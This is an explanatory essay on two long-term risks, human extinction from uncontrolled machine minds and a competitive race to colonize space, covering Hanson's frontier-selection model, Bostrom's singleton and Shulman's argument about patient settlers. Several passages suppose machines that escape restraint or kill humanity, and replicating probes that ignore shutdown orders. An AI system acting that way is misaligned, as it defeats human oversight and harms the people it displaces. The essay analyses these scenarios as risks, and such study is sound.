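# Machine intelligence, human extinction and the waste of resources in space

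## The two outcomes and the conditions they need

The prospect of machines that match or outdo human minds has prompted two fears about the far future. One is that people will build such machines without keeping the power to restrain them, and that biological humans will then die out. The other is that settlers from Earth, human or machine, will race each other for the stars and use most of what they find to stay ahead, leaving very little for anything else. Both are fears about uncontrolled development, meaning development that no person, state or agreement is both able and willing to stop or steer. Each outcome has its own requirements, and some routes to extinction would rule out the race, though it is easy to combine the two into a single story in which the machines that replace humanity go on to consume the resources of space.

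Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed both human extinction and the waste of resources in space. Carl Shulman was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote about emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, close enough to behave as those people would. Anyone with the hardware could duplicate such a mind and run it faster than a living brain, so emulations might soon outnumber people and do almost any job for less. Shulman noted that many writers thought minds like these could cause human extinction "if not carefully controlled", and he cited seven of them, including the judge Richard Posner and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He also warned that competing colonizers could "burn the cosmic commons", evolving to put almost all their resources into colonizing faster.

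Shulman took both claims from other people and argued for neither at length. The phrase about the commons comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which modelled an unregulated race to settle the stars. Shulman's paper is therefore useful for seeing the two fears together, but it offers little independent evidence for either.

### Commons, selection and control

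A superintelligence is a machine mind much better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. An emulation need not be superintelligent. An emulated accountant, for example, is at first only as clever as the original, and the worry is that there could be a billion copies of her by the end of the year.

A commons is a resource that many can use and nobody controls. Halibut boats off Alaska once fished under a single shared catch limit. Each owner gained by reaching the fish first, so owners bought bigger boats and more gear, and by the early 1990s the fleet was taking most of its annual catch in a few openings of about a day each. The limit protected the fish, but the owners wasted money and effort on beating one another. The cosmic commons is the matter and energy beyond Earth that nobody yet owns or controls, and burning it means using up most of it in a race to claim more. Unlike the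 halibut boats, which bought their fuel elsewhere, starships would run on the same matter and energy their owners were racing to claim.

This result can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose ten groups leave Earth. Nine stop for a thousand years at each star to build something they care about, while the tenth stops only long enough to build more ships. After a million years the nine may be happier and more numerous, but the tenth will occupy the frontier. Because of this selection effect, whoever spreads fastest comes to dominate the frontier, whatever most settlers would have preferred. Hanson's argument requires only that settlers differ in their values, or can come to differ, that each colony can act on its own values, and that the process runs for long enough.

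The obvious remedy is an authority that can call off the race. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called such an authority a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Bostrom argued that a merely local power would not be enough, because a state that taxes its fastest growers falls behind states that don't, and selection starts again among states. Shulman added that the singleton has to form before settlers scatter through space, because forming one afterwards may be impossible.

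### How much there is to lose

People use a tiny share of the energy around them. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That averages about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts over the year, much of which is lost as waste heat.

| Quantity | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ watts | |
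| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | about 6,000 times human use |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | about 20 trillion times human use |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 2–4 × 10¹¹ | |
| Stars in the reachable universe | 10²¹–10²³ | billions of Milky Ways |

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. NASA's *Incoming Sunlight* gives an average of 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole Earth, close to the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly 30 per cent of this, and the Earth absorbs the rest. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives the Sun's total output as 3.83 × 10³³ ergs per second, or 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

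Star counts are much rougher. The range for the Milky Way comes from a table of astronomical data in *On the influence of the global cosmological expansion on the local dynamics*. Beyond the Milky Way, the count depends on how far anyone could ever travel. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The reachable universe is all the galaxies that a craft leaving now could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put its outer limit at 16.5 billion light years for travel at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, less than 5 per cent of those now visible. Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, places it where Ord does, at a redshift of about 1.8, where expansion has stretched a galaxy's light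 to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

The top of Ord's range for the number of stars looks too high. Reaching 10²³ would require five trillion stars in the average galaxy, more than ten times as many as the Milky Way has. In *A Map of the Universe*, Gott, Jurić and colleagues used an earlier set of cosmological measurements and a star density that imply about 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars, and a few times 10²¹ is probably a safer estimate. All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which Ord notes is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, the limit on which stars can be reached could disappear.

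### Whether an unused star is a loss

Nearly all of that light now falls on nothing. Calling this a waste, or minding if a race consumed it, requires a further argument, and Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If ten billion people could live around an average star, then the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support 10²³ people at a time, because it has about 10¹³ stars. If every life worth living adds to the good in the world, no matter who lives it or when, then the world loses an immense number of good lives each year that those stars shine on empty space.

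Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures support the same conclusion. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is a huge loss in absolute terms but only about one part in five billion of the total. At that rate, losing 1 per cent would take about 50 million years.

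Burning the commons would be a different kind of loss, since settlers in a race would arrive early and everywhere but gain nothing from it. According to the *Astronomical waste* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, writers now typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, which covers this case.

Many philosophers reject the premise. They hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist cannot lose anything, so leaving a star unsettled deprives no one. Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970s, arguing that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people.

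The objection weakens the case against wasting distant galaxies more than the case against extinction. If machines kill everyone alive, there are more than eight billion victims. People who hold a person-affecting view condemn that as firmly as anyone else, though they don't count the unborn among the victims. (They might find nothing to condemn if humanity dwindled because couples freely chose not to have children.) But almost nobody now alive had any prospect of using distant galaxies, so most of the complaint about burning them depends on the people who might have lived there. The remaining concerns are the interests of anyone who might live long enough to get there and the suffering of the settlers themselves if the race makes their lives miserable, since most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still object to creating wretched ones.

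Derek Parfit raised a problem for the person-affecting view that fits this case almost exactly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a society that chooses to deplete its resources and live well for a time, at a heavy cost to later generations. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries, the people who inherit the depleted world would never have been born if the society had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion has made none of them worse off. Most readers still think the society did something wrong. If they are right, harm to particular people is not all that matters, and the waste of a galaxy's resources may be a loss, though it is unclear how large. Bostrom's astronomical totals need the much stronger premise that extra happy lives count in full.

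People could also disagree about how much human extinction would take away. Shulman and Bostrom both allow that minds made of software might matter. Bostrom wrote in 2004 that it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and that the catastrophe would be a world full of intelligent machinery with nobody conscious in it. Unlike someone who cares about humanity in particular, someone who agrees with him could regard the end of biological humans as terrible for those who die and still think that most of the future's value had survived.

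### What would have to be true

Neither outcome follows from clever machines alone. Five further things matter, and the cases differ mainly in which of them they take for granted.

1. Machines can replace human labour. As long as power stations and chip factories need people, machines that let people die would soon stop working themselves. The race in space depends less on this. Hanson's settlers could in principle be anybody, although Ord thinks that flesh-and-blood humans would find journeys between galaxies particularly difficult.

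2. Nobody can restrain them. "Them" means the machines in the case of extinction and the settlers in the case of the race. Hanson assumed that no one enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so that whoever lands first keeps the place, and it is indeed hard to picture a police force for ships moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) made the outcome turn on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. That leaves room for restraint, provided it comes early.

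3. The machines do not protect humans. Being able to manage without people is some way short of getting rid of them. Machines might care about their makers, or laws might go on guarding human property after humans had stopped earning wages. Bostrom doubted that people could keep faster-growing competitors from taking what they owned in the long run, but he thought it possible that some would strike a lasting bargain with the winning side.

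4. Many rivals leave Earth. A settler with the whole sky to itself has nobody to outrun. The rivals must also be numerous and varied enough for selection to have something to work on, and they must leave before any authority can bind them. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might postpone settlement until it could guarantee the loyalty of everyone it sent.

5. Spending more wins more. A race eats up the prize only if extra fuel keeps buying extra territory. At low speeds it buys a great deal, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed: by Ord's figures, craft limited to a tenth of light speed could get to only a thousandth of the matter available at full light speed. Near the limit the gains shrink. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed adds less than 3 per cent to the volume. Yet a settler who arrives a day before a rival may take the entire star, so a small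 lead could still be worth a large outlay. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* has short hops and many generations, which give selection time to act. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range launches that need few generations, and asks whether even very aggressive settlers would leave significant resources for consumption.

Extinction requires only the first three of these conditions, because a superintelligence could kill everyone without leaving the solar system. It could also leave without any competitors and use the stars for whatever it wanted. Humans would then get nothing from the stars, but the superintelligence would not have burned them in a race.

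The reverse can happen too. Bostrom distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. In the familiar one, the losers run out of resources and die. In the other, they live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing because others take everything new. Strict property law might let them keep all they started with, but it wouldn't stop others from taking the galaxies that no one owned at the start.

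## Hanson's model of an unregulated race to settle the stars

Robin Hanson built his 1998 model to explain why we have found no sign of other civilizations, on Earth or in space, even though they may have had billions of years to spread. Scientists who discussed this puzzle had mostly relied on hunches about what advanced societies would want. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves early, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson thought economic theory could do better. He worked out how settlers would have to behave to stay at the front of an expansion that had already gone on for a very long time, whatever they had wanted at the start.

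Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. Twenty-two years later, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) still cited it as a preprint in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

### The rules of the race

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered places rich in resources, such as stars. Hanson called these places oases. Settlers travel between them by seed, his word for a self-reproducing craft that lands at an oasis, grows a colony out of the material there and then launches more seeds. The argument holds whether a seed carries people, emulations or only a set of instructions. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter that retells the model without the equations, Hanson guessed that a seed might be anything from the size of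 a pollen grain to that of a battleship.

An unsettled oasis goes to whoever lands there first. In 1998 Hanson ignored differences in how hard oases are to defend. In the later chapter he argued that conquest would rarely be worthwhile, because invaders must carry what they need across light-years while defenders can draw on a developed oasis. Weapons that destroy a colony from afar might require few resources, but they would wreck the oasis without giving the attacker its resources.

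Hanson assumed that technology no longer improves and that everybody has the same designs. If technology were still improving, settlers who waited a century for a better engine could overtake those who left at once. He thought the assumptions plausible for a distant future in which people know the laws of physics well and have already tried most of the useful designs.

The model assumes the varied values and independent colonies that selection needs. It also assumes that daughter colonies mostly take after the colony that launched them, so they tend to inherit habits that speed up expansion. The remaining assumptions, which keep the algebra manageable, are that oases are all alike and evenly spread, that the space between them is equally dangerous everywhere, and that a seed that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.

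### How fast the front can move

A colony's success in this race is the number of new colonies it can expect to found. At the leading edge, where every oasis ahead is still empty, that number is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

- x is the length of the hop and v is the speed of the seeds, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. Subtracting the flight leaves T − x/v, the time a colony spends at its oasis before launching.
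- R(T − x/v) is the stock of resources the colony has built up in that time, less the fixed cost of its launching equipment.
- C is the cost of each seed, which depends on how fast and how tough the seed is.
- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one of them, on average, to survive the trip. It rises with distance, because dust grains, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy seeds on the way.

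Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that arrive. A colony with a million units of resources, seeds that each use two units, and one survivor per 100,000 seeds would have G = 5.

The front advances at a speed of x/T, where x is the length of a hop and T is the time between landings. For the frontier to be stable in Hanson's model, settlers must make x/T as large as they can while keeping G at 1 or more, because a line of colonies with G below 1 dies out however fast it travels.

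It follows that G at the frontier is exactly 1. Suppose that colonies at the very front each founded five more. One of them could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther and lose more of them in flight, and it would still found more than one. Its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else and become the new front. The same opening exists whenever G is above 1, so settlers go on trading spare offspring for speed until they have none left to trade. On average, then, only one of all the seeds that a colony launches survives to settle a new oasis. Plants live by the same arithmetic: one may scatter thousands of seeds in its life, and if the population is steady, one of them grows up to replace it. (Where the front is curved there is more room ahead than behind, and settlers slow down a little so that more seeds survive to fill it.)

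Losses on this scale make toughness extremely valuable. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year, and one plain seed in a million survives the first half of a trip. One in a million of those survives the second half, so a colony has to launch a trillion seeds to land one. A seed that can penetrate twice as far faces half the risk per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole trip is the same as a plain seed's chance of surviving half of it, one in a million. A colony then needs only a million seeds to land one, and would put up to a million times as many resources into each. Doubling the penetration distance again reduces the number needed to a thousand.

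### A worked example

Hanson left R and A as general functions for most of the paper. The numbers here are illustrative, chosen to make the sums easy. In this example, a colony stays at its oasis for a time s, and its resources grow as (s/s₀)ᵏ, where s₀ is the time it takes to gather enough resources for one seed and k sets how steeply resources grow after that. Each seed takes one unit of resources to make. The share of seeds still alive after a distance x is e^(−x/L), so about 37 per cent survive a trip of length L.

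Setting G = 1 means that (s/s₀)ᵏ = e^(x/L), and taking logarithms gives the longest hop a colony can afford after a stay of s:

x = kL · ln(s/s₀)

A colony that waits longer can make a longer hop, but each extra year adds less distance than the one before. The flight takes 1/v years per light-year whatever the colony does, so the colony does best by maximizing the distance it gains per year of waiting. This happens when ln(s/s₀) = 1, which gives a best stay of s = e·s₀, or about 2.7 times s₀, and a best hop of x = kL.

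If k = 20, L = 1 light-year, s₀ = 10 years and v = 0.5c (half the speed of light), a colony stays for 27 years and launches e²⁰ seeds, about 485 million. They fly 20 light-years in 40 years, and one of them survives. The front covers 20 light-years every 67 years, or about 0.3c.

| Change to the example, at no extra cost per seed | Stay (years) | Hop (light-years) | Flight (years) | Speed of the front |
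|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 20 | 40 | 0.30c |
| Seeds fly at 0.99c | 27 | 20 | 20 | 0.42c |
| Half the risk per light-year (L = 2) | 27 | 40 | 80 | 0.37c |
| Colonies start up twice as fast (s₀ = 5) | 14 | 20 | 40 | 0.37c |

Nearly doubling the speed of the ships makes the front only about 40 per cent faster, because colonists still spend 27 years at each stop. Faster growth and tougher seeds can matter as much as faster ships. If the colonists kept to 20 light-year hops but halved the risk per light-year, one seed in 22,000 would arrive instead of one in 485 million, and they could spend 22,000 times as much on each seed.

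The example also fits Hanson's result that, if the risk per light-year is constant, settlers at the front never launch while their growth is still speeding up. In year 10 the colony's resources are doubling about every four months. By year 27, when the colony launches, they are doubling every eleven months. Hanson cautiously inferred that if the first of our descendants to colonize space behaved roughly like settlers at the front, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow down, after a long history of speeding up.

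### What the front leaves behind

Most settled space eventually lies far behind the front, so what happens there determines how much the race consumes. Some seeds fall behind by chance alone. Latecomers find more of the oases taken and stay longer at each stop to produce more seeds, so each generation tends to fall further back. Hanson assumed that they keep the preferences of their ancestors, who were selected for keeping up with the front. They therefore spend their resources chasing it and won't wait for anything that grows slowly.

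Many resources in space grow slowly by an impatient colonist's standards. Enclosing a star to catch its light or extracting its mass may take too long to yield an acceptable return. The model therefore predicts large amounts of unused resources behind the front. Hanson compared the expansion to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, a few oases are never settled at all. For example, if a colony can launch at most a billion seeds, it cannot replace itself by aiming at a region where the chance of finding an open oasis is less than one in a billion.

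Hanson proposed this model as an explanation for the dead sky. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This is hard to reconcile with the view that settlers use up everything they reach, but it is what one would expect under Hanson's model after the front of settlement had passed. In a mailing-list reply of March 1998, Hanson suggested to the computer engineer Wei Dai that a wave of settlers might already have passed through here without staying long. He proposed that astronomers could check by looking for a distant wall of fresh activity, a shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, or the debris of mines, launchers and failed seeds.

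So the title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* overstates the result. Colonies at the front spend all they have gathered on seeds, and nearly all of those seeds are lost, but they may have gathered only a tiny fraction of the resources there. Hanson never estimated that fraction. It depends on the function R, and he required only that R rise with time.

Putting physical quantities into the worked example shows how small the fraction could be. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considered interstellar probes of about 10 kilograms. The kinetic energy of 485 million such probes at half the speed of light equals less than a fifth of a second of the Sun's output. Thousand-tonne seeds would weigh 100,000 times as much, so launching the same number would take about five hours of the Sun's output. Launch losses and slowing down at the destination would add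 to this, but a star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years. A race could still be ruinous if settlers could quickly turn most of a star into fuel and gained by doing so, a possibility that Hanson's equations leave open.

Many people have nonetheless thought the race enormously wasteful. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, an online essay, treats space colonization as closer to a tragedy of the commons than a contest over a fixed prize. That may be right, but it needs an argument that extra spending keeps winning extra territory on a large scale, and Hanson's 1998 paper doesn't give one.

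Hanson has not always expected settlers to leave empty regions behind them. In *The Great Filter* (1998), which he dated eleven weeks after the other paper, he expected them to use nearly all the matter and energy they could economically reach, even in out-of-the-way places like the solar system, and to return if disaster wiped out a colony. In the 2021 paper, Hanson and colleagues again assumed that settled regions look clearly different and stay that way. Because we see no such regions, they inferred that alien settlers, if they exist, probably spread at more than half the speed of light. Slower settlers would leave large altered regions for us to see, whereas very fast ones would arrive soon after the light that revealed them. They acknowledged that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case we could not infer the settlers' speed from the sky.

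These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The 1998 model follows only the first wave of settlers, and Hanson listed the slower waves behind it as perhaps its most serious omission. People content with slow growth could come later and use the trunks. They might matter more than the first wave to what happens to the resources in the long run.

### Life at the edge

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes how settlers might live near the front a million years from now. Despite advanced technology and the resources of whole star systems, nobody is comfortable. Colonies grow as fast as they can and neglect what happens to the oasis after the seeds have gone. They spend little on luxuries, because settlers who spent more have fallen behind. Hanson likened their lives to those of most wild animals and of people living at subsistence, though he thought they could still find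 value and happiness in them.

Settlers who have fallen behind the front prefer a small chance of going much faster, even if they will probably go much slower, because a reliable middling speed guarantees that they will never catch up. Some settlers might also cooperate. Hanson imagined groups of related colonies along a single path that shut out intruders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Such groups would waste fewer seeds than colonies acting alone, so a very intense race might favour cooperation among neighbours even while it ruled out cooperation across the front.

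The chapter also undercuts the burnt landscape of the 1998 paper. Suppose that colonies usually leave a handful of settlers behind when they launch. The delay to the seeds is tiny, so selection works only weakly against the habit, but the handful can go on to develop the oasis and then resettle its deserted neighbours. On a cosmic timescale the region fills up quickly. What becomes of it then depends on the tastes of whoever stayed, which the race did little to shape. A universe full of such people would have lost its kindling and kept most of its wood. (Carl Shulman's later objection, that settlers could deliberately put off their other aims until the race was over, goes further.)

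### When coordination is still possible

In Hanson's model, the crucial era for coordination begins when competing groups first become able to leave for the stars. While the economy around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, people who leave without permission pose little threat, because richer and better-equipped pursuers can overrun them later. Once growth and invention slow, the pursuers lose that advantage. Colonists with the same technology and a long head start are then very hard to catch, and threats or rewards from home no longer affect what they do.

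Taken together with the 1998 paper, this is worrying for anyone who hopes to intervene late. The same slowdown in growth that makes it worthwhile for competitive colonists to launch in earnest also takes away the power to stop them. A government that waited until a race was visible might already have lost control of it.

In a later blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson guessed that a future world government might ban interstellar settlement because independent colonies could undo its rules on population, competition and changing values, and distance would make them almost impossible to supervise. But even if the ban had stopped every earlier attempt, one group that escaped and kept spreading could defeat it.

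Ivliev is more hopeful about control. He argues that advanced machines would treat runaway copying as a major danger, so they would spread slowly and quietly, and the civilization that launched the probes would keep the power to shut each one down. Such control is more plausible for slow probes than for fast ones. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, his more cautious figure, a probe takes about ten million years to cross the galaxy, while a radio order crosses it a hundred times faster. But if a probe's copies had changed enough to ignore the order, somebody would have to go after them.

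Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He set this bar low on purpose, because there is seldom good reason to trust forecasts about the year one million. The estimate also covers only some of our descendants, so a reader could accept it in full and still think that the other 95 per cent would live quite differently and that the race would use up very little of the resources in space.

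### Values that pass down the line

The chapter closes by noting that the argument needs personalities that are stable enough from one generation to the next, enough generations of colonies, and enough variety among the colonists. The first and third requirements are open to an objection from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he argued that the urge to fill every niche comes from Darwinian evolution, and that minds which no longer breed or compete as animals do have little reason to keep it. He expected advanced civilizations to stay compact and become more efficient, like city-states, rather than build empires. Distance would make a sprawling civilization slow to communicate and awkward to run, and an advanced civilization could live for an extremely long time on the energy around its own star.

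This prediction may well be right about most civilizations, but the selection effect needs only a few exceptions. Hanson and colleagues conceded in 2021 that perhaps only a tiny share of civilizations would ever start expanding in this way, though they pointed out that those few would have an outsized influence on the universe.

Ćirković's argument is stronger against the assumption that daughter colonies resemble their parents. Genes are copied faithfully and nobody chooses them, whereas software minds might rewrite their own goals at every stop. If they did so often enough, a fast-moving line would not stay fast, and selection could not build on its speed. But some minds might choose to fix their goals permanently. Hanson noted that one or two groups determined to reach the front whatever it took could, given enough generations, make the model accurate there.

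### Short hops and many generations

In the worked example, settlers need about 5,000 hops to cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide, so there is plenty of time for selection. Two lines of colonists whose fronts differ in speed by 1 per cent would arrive eight months apart after one hop and about 3,400 years apart at the far side of the galaxy. Long before then, the slower line would find every good oasis taken.

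Colonists gain more from haste when they spend a larger share of each generation on the ground. In the example they spend 27 years out of 67, so launching without any delay would raise the speed of the front from 0.3c to 0.5c. Other models of settlement use the same basic formula with different numbers. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) begins with hops of 10 to 20 light-years but also considers hops of 100. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, each 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years, and building the next probes takes another thousand. Eliminating the building time would speed up the front by only a tenth. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) adds that if probes are slow enough, or take long enough to launch, the motion of the stars can spread settlement faster than the probes do. Such settlers would gain very little from stripping an oasis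 quickly.

A simulation gives some support to the idea that fast travel favors rapacious settlers. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) modeled civilizations as organisms living on hosts, gave them random strategies and let them spread through a synthetic Milky Way. Mutualist strategies did better when interstellar travel was slow, much as slow-breeding species do on remote islands. When travel was fast enough, parasitic strategies eventually won. The researchers thought such speeds would take so much energy per ton that mutualists probably prevail in the real galaxy. Because the simulation takes its strategies from biology, it does not independently test whether the biology applies to civilizations, but it suggests that Hanson's race needs fast ships as well as diverse crews.

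The model's most fragile assumption is that hops are short. They are short in the example because L is one light-year, so only about one seed in 10⁴³ would survive a flight of 100 light-years. But nobody knows what L would be for a mature technology, and the best hop grows in proportion to L. If L were 5,000 light-years, the best hop would be 100,000 light-years, and settlers could reach any star in the galaxy directly from home. The flight across would take 200,000 years at half the speed of light, and cutting the 27-year stay in half would save less than 14 years. There would also be no succession of colonies in which the fast could displace the slow, so the people who sent the first ships would settle the galaxy according to whatever they valued when they launched.

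In 2008 Hanson explicitly assumed that interstellar travel is neither too hard nor too easy, and that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. If seeds can make such voyages, direct launches to distant galaxies could skip most of the generations over which settlers become rapacious in his model.

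## Settlers who postpone their other aims until the race is over

Selection at the frontier depends on what settlers do there, whatever they plan to do later. In 2012 Carl Shulman used this point to argue that a race to settle space need not favour people who care only about the race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations expanding into an otherwise empty universe from about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done about the waste. But if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and the Eudaimonians wasted none of their half, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

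Shulman expected something close to an even split, because the Eudaimonians could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and then start creating good lives. He gave four reasons why they would lose almost nothing by waiting.

One reason is that instructions weigh very little. A self-reproducing probe already has to carry an artificial intelligence, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions for what to do once the expansion ends might add one part in a billion to the data. They could spell out the goal or just tell the probe to obey later orders. Engines, shielding and factories might outweigh the data many times over, so Shulman guessed that the addition would slow the ships by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹²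 = 0.01 light-years behind them, which a ship near the speed of light covers in less than four days.

Shulman also argued that digital minds can resist mutation. Computers can compare spare copies of a file and correct any differences, so Eudaimonian probes should pass on their aims far more faithfully than animals pass on their genes.

Speed also becomes less valuable over time. Locusts stuck behind the front might dismantle solar systems for a tiny chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to send the leaders slightly better advice. Early on, the Eudaimonians would do such things too, as long as they gained more than they burned. But as unclaimed galaxies run out, extra speed gains them less, and they have no reason to burn the last star. It helps that half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so settlers reach most galaxies late, when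 few are left to claim.

The remaining reason is that the reachable universe is finite, which matters more than it might seem.

### How small the penalty has to be

A penalty of one part in a trillion puts the Eudaimonians one light-year behind for every trillion light-years traveled. The reachable universe is only about 33 billion light-years across, so the race ends long before the Locusts can surround them. In an endless universe, the same penalty would be decisive. If the two civilizations started 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians would end up with a sphere about 10 trillion light-years across, and the Locusts would get the infinite space outside it.

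The same geometry gives the share of the reachable universe that the Eudaimonians would get:

share = 1/2 − 3εR / 8D

Here ε is the fraction by which the Eudaimonians are slower, R is the radius of the reachable universe (16.5 billion light-years) and D is the distance between the two starting points. The formula assumes that both sides launch together and fly at constant speeds, that ships can pass stars held by others, and that whoever reaches a place first keeps it. The formula holds until ε reaches D/R, or about six parts in ten billion. Above that, the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians, who keep only a sphere of radius D/(2ε).

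| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Eudaimonian share if D is 10 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.9% |
| One in ten billion | 1 light-year | 44% |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 3% |
| One in a hundred | 100 million light-years | almost nothing |

Shulman's figure is safe, but by a smaller margin than a lag of 0.01 light-years suggests. The Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything if their penalty were one part in a billion, and he thought the instructions might increase the probe's data by that fraction. His conclusion therefore holds only if the data are a small part of the ship. Rivals that started a million light-years apart could tolerate a penalty 100,000 times as large for the same share.

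The launch date matters much more than the payload. If both sides travel at nearly the speed of light from starting points 10 light-years apart, a civilization that leaves one year late gets 45 per cent of the space instead of 50. If it leaves ten years late, the Locusts arrive before it has launched anything. A commenter on a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a similar worry, that a rush to launch could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. Under Shulman's idea of sending orders later, the Eudaimonians could avoid this by launching at once and deciding afterwards what the probes should build. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that they could think for millions of years and still get a message to nearly all of the galaxies.

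### Patience, money and defence

In the comments on Shulman's post, Robin Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It could do this by competing as hard as everyone else at first and using its oases only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But Hanson thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

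Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay for a payload of happiness, because the sponsors would get nothing back and a plain replicator would be easier to build. Shulman thought that the first launches would require a huge mobilization of resources, and that spreading Locusts was unlikely to win much support. Probes with other aims could offer their sponsors scientific information, a buffer against alien settlers or, within our galaxy, materials shipped home over millions of years. The commenter replied that self-interested investors might ask for private paradises, some containing suffering minds. This is a fair objection to the name "Eudaimonian", because Shulman's strategy would preserve whatever the builders wanted, including things that nobody else would call good.

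The same commenter pointed out that settlers who cannot defend their oases with a small share of their resources would have to keep putting everything into weapons after the expansion ended. Shulman, like Hanson, thought distance would help defenders. The threat of attack might rule out very slow plans, such as stretching a star's energy over trillions of years, but owners could use the energy quickly instead.

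Later writers have taken both sides. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if star systems are easy to defend, the way they are first divided could last indefinitely. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people told him that defence wins in space. One commenter on his talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 per cent, and inferred that leaving Locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. That estimate assumes that nothing is lost if defence wins, which is true only if the Eudaimonians also reach the stars in time.

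### Whether an unused aim can last

Hanson and Shulman disagree mainly about inheritance. Hanson's race depends on small changes from one colony to the next, whereas Shulman assumes that a line of copies can carry an aim for billions of years without acting on it or changing it. If Shulman is right, Eudaimonians and Locusts behave alike at the front, so selection can hardly favor one over the other.

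An aim that nobody is using is unusually likely to decay, because a seed that loses its final instructions still flies just as well, while a faulty navigation program would kill it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares goals that no longer help in competition to the feet that whales' ancestors had. A colony that forgot its purpose would gain only a trillionth in speed, so its descendants would not take over the front of the expansion, but the aim could still be lost gradually over many hops. Suppose that settlers need 1,000 hops to reach the farthest galaxies. If one copy in a million loses the aim at each hop, 99.9 per cent of the lines still have it at the end. If one in a hundred loses it, fewer than one line in 20,000 still has it.

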